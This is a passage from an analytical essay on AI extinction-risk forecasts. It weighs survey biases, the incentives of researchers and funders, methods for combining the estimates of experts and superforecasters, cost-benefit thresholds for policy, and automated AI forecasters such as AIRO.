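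The long-range dates have moved unevenly. The AI Impacts forecast for machines that can do every task was 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The 13-year shift happened in a little over a year, after the release of ChatGPT. We should expect some movement as people learn from events. But 15 of the 18 individual tasks in both the 2016 and 2023 surveys had later dates in 2023, while the date for doing all tasks was earlier. It is hard to think of a single view of AI progress that would explain both changes.

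Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also write that the field as a whole lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check calibration. Language models drafted their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and researchers checked it. Sarma and colleagues do see some value in the direction of change, because surveys, forecasting markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates. These methods aren't fully independent, since the people who use them follow the same news.

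Some better tests are coming soon. One measure of AI progress, from the testing organization METR, is the length of the longest software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they would take a human expert. In April 2026 the record was 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and gave a 50% chance of eight hours by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028. In the XPT, superforecasters had expected slower progress than experts, so the order is reversed, at least on this question. Any comparison of the two groups' scores will have to account for the fact that only late respondents could see the results for a powerful new model, which METR added on May 8, near the end of the survey.

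If experts do underestimate AI progress, their estimates of catastrophe may also be too low. Based on the experts' own answers in LEAP, correcting this error alone would raise their estimates at most from 2% to 5% for 2050 and from 5% to 10% for 2100, even if they learned that rapid progress was certain. The larger increase, a factor of 2.5, is modest compared with the disagreement between the groups in the XPT. We can't tell from progress in mathematics or software whether the 10% is right.

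### Who answers the surveys

AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers in 2023, and 15% of those it could reach responded. It offered $50, sent several reminders, and described the subject only as the future of AI progress so that worried researchers would have no special reason to take part. Grace considers it highly implausible that worried researchers produced the 5% median. Her best evidence is that researchers who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave 5%.

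This makes a large bias unlikely, but a small one could still move the median. On the question about extremely bad outcomes, 58% of respondents gave a probability of at least 5%. If researchers with that view were 1.4 times as likely to respond as the rest (for example, 17.4% against 12.6%), only half of all researchers would hold it, and any stronger bias would put the true median below 5%. The true median would probably still be a few percent. It could be as low as 1 in 10,000 only if the people who declined had completely different beliefs from those who answered.

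At least one researcher declined because of the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI society, read them and thought they promoted the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Others like him may have been among the 492 people who opened the survey and left without answering anything. If all 492 had given less than 5%, the share giving at least 5% would have fallen from 58% to 49%, just enough to lower the median. Most of them probably left for other reasons, and Grace notes that extinction was first mentioned on the third page. Dietterich's objection still applies to those who stayed, because a survey that asks about extinction may lead people to take it more seriously than they otherwise would.

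Asking an open question avoids this. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* suggests that they are not. Grace criticizes the low response rate, about 4% of those invited. Even with a perfect sample, the result wouldn't contradict the AI Impacts survey. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still name misinformation as her main worry because she thinks it is nearly certain. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents said that AI making it easy to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other scenario.

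The MIT panel drew on people who work on AI risk, including staff of government safety institutes, corporate risk managers and academics. People who think a danger is serious are more likely to work on it, and their funding may then depend on others agreeing with them. Researchers who build AI systems probably chose that work partly because they were less worried about the danger. The Queensland researchers say that anonymous answers limited the influence of individual interests. Anonymity makes it harder to gain from exaggerating, but it doesn't change who is on the panel.

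Money could also influence the people who design a survey. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on AI safety, paid for the AI Impacts survey. Grace replies that funding for this kind of work is easy to find, so researchers have little reason to please any funder, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. The random assignment of questions and the published data are better safeguards against bias than either of these, because other people can check them.

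Employees of AI companies have incentives both to overstate and to understate the risk. Axios reports that some people saw Hubinger's statement as "fear marketing", since a product that might end the world must be powerful, and Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Others called it a public relations disaster. Warnings like his could bring regulation, frighten investors and reduce the value of his colleagues' shares, so a company that wanted only to make money might prefer its staff to keep quiet. Coxon had already resigned when he made his accusation, which removes some of these motives. Surveys of current staff can miss some of the most worried people because, like him, they have left.

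Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 and says he can speak more freely as a result. He recently put the risk at 10% to 20%, then told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". If he is right, incentives could strongly influence these estimates, because there is little evidence to constrain them.

LEAP offers a limited check on whether forecasters' employers influence their forecasts. In its first three rounds, the institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when about 20 would be expected by chance. Company staff were therefore not much more optimistic about AI progress than everyone else, though each group had only about 70 to 120 members, so moderate differences could have gone unnoticed. Those rounds asked about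 AI's abilities, adoption and economic effects, and employees have more reason to shade their answers when asked whether their company's product could kill people.

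## How much weight AI researchers' estimates deserve

When Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, several writers objected to the number itself. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) points out that most people will take "10%" from a senior researcher at Anthropic for an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) calls such figures "a hunch with a percent sign". *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable on the subject. These writers are right that nobody measured or calculated the 10%, but governments still have to decide how much to spend on the danger and what to forbid.

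### Whether governments should use the numbers

In an essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case against using these estimates. A forecaster can defend a probability by counting past cases, by calculating from a theory, or by asking people to trust her judgment. For asteroids, researchers can count thousands of small impacts, extrapolate to large ones, and use physics to work out how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Nobody can extrapolate like this from today's AI accidents to extinction, so forecasters have to rely on judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government that limits people's freedom should give them reasons they can examine. If it bans the open release of AI models, for example, it should justify the ban to the people it hurts with more than a forecaster's reputation.

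They also argue that you can't tell from a good track record whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, they calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first had the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

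These figures are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck on ordinary questions hides the difference between them. If both answer the same questions, most of that luck cancels out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough with either score. The forecasters would disagree on only about 1,000 of them. Large exaggerations are easier to detect, and a few hundred forecasts are enough to identify someone who says 1% when the true chance is one in a million.

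Their argument about transfer is stronger. If someone with an excellent record of forecasting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't believe her, because forecasting elections doesn't test her judgment about aliens. In the XPT's early results, accuracy was unrelated to views on long-run risk, so those results don't show that forecasting skill carries over to extinction either.

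Karger and colleagues reply to this kind of skepticism that anyone who sets priorities without explicit probabilities is using implicit ones. Narayanan and Kapoor use one when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader objected in a comment on their essay that if forecasts are too unreliable to justify restrictions, they are also too unreliable to support that claim. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to limit freedom, while *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* puts it on anyone who rejects using the XPT's forecasts as a default. Assigning the burden of proof may settle a political argument, but it doesn't provide evidence about the risk.

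Explicit forecasts also let researchers track how beliefs about risks and policies change, as Karger told Rodriguez and Harris. But Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that experts turn vague fears into precise numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They want forecasters to publish their evidence and reasoning, as the XPT did, and policymakers to ignore surveys that report only a combined figure. That is a sensible standard for a government considering costly restrictions.

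Another option, which Lohn (2026) recommends in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, is to ask experts for a probability, the strength of the evidence that the catastrophe will happen, and the strength of the evidence that it won't. If an expert says 25%, a policymaker would want to know whether she is certain that those are the odds or has evidence worth 0.1% for the catastrophe, 0.3% against it, and no idea about the remaining 99.6%.

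Lohn's method still needs accurate numbers. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined certainty is 32%. If they represent certainty that there will be no catastrophe, one of Lohn's formulas gives about 4%. Lohn concedes that people might answer the method's extra questions less accurately than they estimate probabilities, because they have had less practice.

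### Specialists or generalists

AI researchers know how the systems work, which should help them predict what AI will be able to do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

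Specialists have also been badly wrong. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's AI, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the best-known of these problems.

The strongest objection to giving AI researchers' estimates extra weight is that predicting what AI can do is only part of predicting extinction. The rest depends on how companies, governments and armies use AI and respond to its failures, and training AI models doesn't make anyone an expert on that. In the XPT, different expectations about when powerful AI will arrive explained little of the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. Most of the disagreement was about what such AI would do, and the experts have no demonstrated advantage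 in predicting that.

The case for generalists is that they pay attention to base rates and have learned from being wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust superforecasters over AI experts if they had to trust anyone. Karger and colleagues also expected superforecasters to be more accurate, because specialists tend to predict too many of the events that their theories imply. But they thought specialists might be better at identifying early warning signs, and gave even odds that mixed teams would beat teams of only specialists or only superforecasters.

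In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) argues that claims that AI will soon transform the world deserve a low starting probability because "crazy things rarely happen", but that the people making them have predicted AI's abilities better than many of their critics. Williams remains skeptical about how fast and how large the changes will be, but thinks the chance of being wrong should weigh heavily in public decisions.

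The best reply to the case for generalists is that a base rate helps only if the future resembles the past cases it was drawn from, and people who worry about AI predict that it won't. Superforecasters expected slow change, which contributed to their poor forecasts of AI progress but helped their forecasts of climate technology.

In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock says he has never thought subject experts were useless, but that on some kinds of questions they know less than they think. Extinction risk is probably one of those questions, because nobody gets feedback on their estimates of it. AI researchers' estimates therefore deserve extra weight on how soon AI will gain particular abilities, but little or no extra weight on how likely those abilities are to kill everyone. Sarma and colleagues suggest scoring forecasts by researchers, superforecasters and markets of AI milestones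 six months to two years away, and using the scores to weight their longer-range forecasts. This would improve the weights for forecasts of AI progress, but wouldn't show whose estimates of the consequences are right.

### Combining 3% and 0.38%

A government that trusts both groups could average their estimates. Shendruk objects that this turns "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number". Averaging does reduce the effect of individual mistakes, but it can't remove a mistake everyone shares.

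The plain average of the XPT medians is (3% + 0.38%)/2, or 1.69%. This is the right estimate if one of the groups is correct and each is equally likely to be.

The other common method is to average the logarithms of the odds, which is equivalent to multiplying the two odds and taking the square root. The experts' odds are 0.03/0.97, or 0.0309, and the superforecasters' are 0.0038/0.9962, or 0.0038. The combined odds are 0.0109, a probability of 1.07%. This method makes sense if both groups are estimating the same risk from much the same evidence, and each is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by the same factor.

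Another advantage of the log-odds method is that it gives the same result whether the groups update on new evidence before or after someone combines their estimates. Suppose a discovery multiplies the odds of extinction by ten. The log-odds method gives 9.8% in either order, while the plain average gives 13.6% if the groups update first and 14.7% if they update afterwards.

An analyst can also give the groups unequal weights.

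| Weight on experts | Plain average | Average in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.04% | 0.64% |
| 50% | 1.69% | 1.07% |
| 75% | 2.35% | 1.80% |

Changing the weights matters more here than changing the method. Weighting by the number of people in each group would give the experts about 25% of the weight, but group sizes reflect who took part in the tournament, not who knew more. Estimates also varied widely within the groups, which the medians don't show. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a quarter of the XPT's AI experts gave 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecasters' median, and another quarter gave 12% or more.

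Both averages must fall between the two estimates, but other methods can give a result outside that range. If the groups had independent evidence, we should multiply the factors by which each group's evidence changed the odds, instead of averaging their conclusions. For example, if both groups started from a 0.1% chance of extinction, the experts' evidence raised the odds by a factor of 31 and the superforecasters' by a factor of 3.8, which together imply a probability of 10.5%. If both had started from 50%, the same two estimates would imply about 0.012%. The XPT's participants read the same background material and each other's arguments, so their evidence was far from independent, and an average is more reasonable.

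### Why doubt about calibration pulls both ways

Someone who distrusts a low estimate may have more reason to worry than someone who accepts it. Suppose an expert says 1%, and we think the true chance is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%. We should act on the average of the three, which is 3.7%. This is higher than the expert's estimate because the 10% raises the average far more than the 0.1% lowers it. Applying the same tenfold uncertainty to the superforecasters' 0.38% gives 1.4%.

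Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, warns that "means are misleading" when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Bates's best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6%, but the essay emphasizes that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. The mean and the probability that the risk is low can both be useful. In the example above, there is a two in three chance that the true figure is 1% or lower. But someone deciding whether to pay for protection needs the mean, 3.7%, because protection is worth most if the true chance is 10%.

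The calculation assumes that, before hearing the expert, we thought a 10% risk as likely as a 0.1% risk. People have feared many catastrophes that never came, so we might have started much lower. Suppose we would have guessed 1 in 10,000, and thought we could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the expert's answers contain random errors, we should move only part of the way from our guess to her 1%. Measuring both uncertainties in powers of ten, with d for ours and e for hers, the share of the distance we should move is

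d²/(d² + e²)

Here d is 1. If the expert's typical error is also a factor of ten, e is 1 and we should move halfway from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Counted in powers of ten, the halfway point is 1 in 1,000. The table shows this middle estimate and the average, which is the probability to act on.

| Expert's typical error | Middle estimate | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Factor of 10 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
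| Factor of 30 | 0.04% | 0.3% |

The averages are higher than the middle estimates because uncertainty still raises them, as described above. But the low starting point lowers them by more, so all three are below the expert's 1%. If we had started at 1% ourselves, a typical error of a factor of ten would have given an average of about 3%.

This correction doesn't suit every estimate. Superforecasters usually start from a base rate, so moving their 0.38% toward a low starting point would count the base rate twice. The correction suits the experts' 3% better, though some of them will have considered base rates too.

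We could find out which effect is larger for less severe events. To do this, we could collect 200 unrelated ones that AI researchers give about a 1% chance, such as a particular type of AI accident happening within two years. We should expect about seven of them to happen if the true rate is 3.7%, and fewer than one if it is 0.3%. We could also ask the same researchers the same question months later in a different format. If someone who said 1% now says 1 in 10,000, her answers contain a lot of random error, and we should give them less weight.

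To estimate the probability of extinction, we would still have to choose a starting point, and reasonable reference classes give very different ones. Harford suggests that we might learn something about larger losses from AI by studying smaller ones. But titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe today's systems, not the ones people fear.

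### What a tenfold error would change

An estimate can be wrong by a factor of ten and still lead to the right decision. A risk researcher quoted by the AI critic Gary Marcus recommends starting with the decision, because a probability of doom matters only if it would change what somebody does.

Ranking risks requires less accuracy than many other uses of these estimates, because a group that exaggerates every risk tenfold still ranks them in the same order. The public's answers offer some support for using estimates this way, since changing the question lowered the estimates enormously but had little effect on AI's share of the total. In the XPT, both experts and superforecasters thought AI more than five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. If they overestimated only AI's risk tenfold, correcting the error would put AI below nuclear war but not below natural causes, which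 both groups considered at least 95 times less likely than AI. If the experts on MIT's panel overestimated all 24 AI risks by a similar factor, their ranking is more useful than their percentages.

Errors matter more when an estimate is close to a threshold for action. If a government acts only on risks above 1%, it would act on the experts' estimate of 3% but not on the superforecasters' 0.38%, and a tenfold error in either estimate could reverse the decision. Forecasters who know the threshold may also be tempted to round up. Karger and colleagues think researchers should instead teach policymakers to take smaller risks seriously, because exaggerated forecasts would damage researchers' credibility.

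The probability threshold for taking an action should depend on what the action costs. Suppose a policy would remove one hundredth of the risk of extinction by AI, and a government values each of 8.2 billion lives at $1 million. Counting only people alive today, the policy's benefit would be $82 trillion multiplied by the probability of extinction by AI.

| Estimated risk | Expected lives saved | Benefit |
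|---|---|---|
| 3% (experts) | 2.5 million | $2.5 trillion |
| 1.69% (plain average) | 1.4 million | $1.4 trillion |
| 1.07% (average in log-odds) | 880,000 | $880 billion |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 310,000 | $310 billion |
| 0.038% (a tenth of that) | 31,000 | $31 billion |

If the policy costs $10 billion, it is worth adopting on every row, so we don't need to decide who is right. At $1 trillion, the answer depends even on how the estimates are averaged. The arguments about calibration therefore matter much more for stopping AI development than for funding safety research.

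All of this depends on the policy removing a hundredth of the risk, which is another guess. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, notes that reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. That means removing a thirtieth of the risk if the risk is 3%, and more than a quarter if it is 0.38%. If the risk is 0.038%, the reduction is impossible. Anyone who promises a reduction in percentage points is therefore also claiming that the total risk is at least that large.

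Choosing between policies against the same risk doesn't require an accurate estimate of the total risk. Karger and colleagues compare policies that reduce a risk by 1% for $1 million, 2% for $100 million and 5% for $1 billion. If these percentages are shares of the total risk, a tenfold error in the total changes how many lives each policy saves, but not which policy saves the most per dollar or within a given budget. The percentages still have to be about right, and they are hard to estimate because it is unclear what would happen without any safety policy. As another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out, companies make AI more controllable anyway, as part of ordinary product development.

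Narayanan and Kapoor would choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Better computer security at AI companies might qualify. An advantage of this rule is that it requires hardly any information about the risk, but it excludes anything resembling insurance, which wastes money if the danger doesn't exist.

Deciding that a risk can be ignored requires confidence that it is very small. If the superforecasters' estimate for extinction by AI were ten times too high, the risk would still be about 1 in 2,600, far above what most people would ignore when everyone's life is at stake. If it were 10,000 times too high, the risk might be negligible, and the record on very small probabilities doesn't rule out an error that large. Anyone who gives a much lower estimate would also have to allow for mistakes in the argument behind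 it.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry that this reasoning leads to a version of Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweighs everything else. Governments can reasonably ignore the possibility of an alien invasion, although nobody can prove that its probability is below one in a billion. AI differs because the technology exists, is improving quickly, and worries many people who know it well. These differences are enough to justify cheap precautions and research, but they don't establish any particular probability.

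### AI forecasters

Governments can now also get estimates from AI systems. In September, Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the project that Harford described. Four leading AI models search the web, read sources and give probabilities with short explanations, and the institute reports the median. It repeats this every week, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

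The first published forecasts put the chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe at 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The figures for 2050 and 2100 are about two and a half to three times those LEAP's experts gave for a similar question. The four models' answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, with a median of 6%, so at least three of them must have been about 4.5% or higher.

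That agreement is weak evidence. OpenAI made two of the models and Anthropic made the other two, so the models probably learned from similar data and may share mistakes. They can also find published human estimates on the web. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with prediction-market prices when it had seen those prices. If AIRO's models adjust their answers toward the XPT or LEAP estimates, averaging those answers with human forecasts would count the same opinions twice.

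The main reason to listen to AI forecasters is their record on ordinary questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people who mostly worked alone. The institute acknowledges that the comparison is old and planned a new round for the fall. By November, Alexander was writing that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions.

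Even if AI researchers performed as well as superforecasters, that would not show that either group is calibrated below 1%. *The copier line* reports that the superforecasters' score on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms covers only 57 resolved questions. Even if every question had concerned an event with a 1% chance, which is a hundred times AIRO's 0.01%, there would have been a 56% chance that none of the events happened.

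AI forecasters have also done poorly on the kinds of question that matter most here. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would that year solve a Millennium Prize Problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions, which are about what will happen if something else does. AIRO relies on such questions to estimate how the danger depends on AI progress. Its models' estimated probability of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 under the assumption of faster progress over the next six months, but nobody knows whether that factor is about right.

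Unlike human experts, AI forecasters can answer a huge number of questions without tiring. Researchers could ask them about thousands of rare events with short deadlines, such as floods and bank failures, in several formats, and score the answers logarithmically. Within a year or two, the scores could show whether the systems can tell a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance. This would not test the 6% estimate, which depends on how AI itself will develop and what people will do with it.
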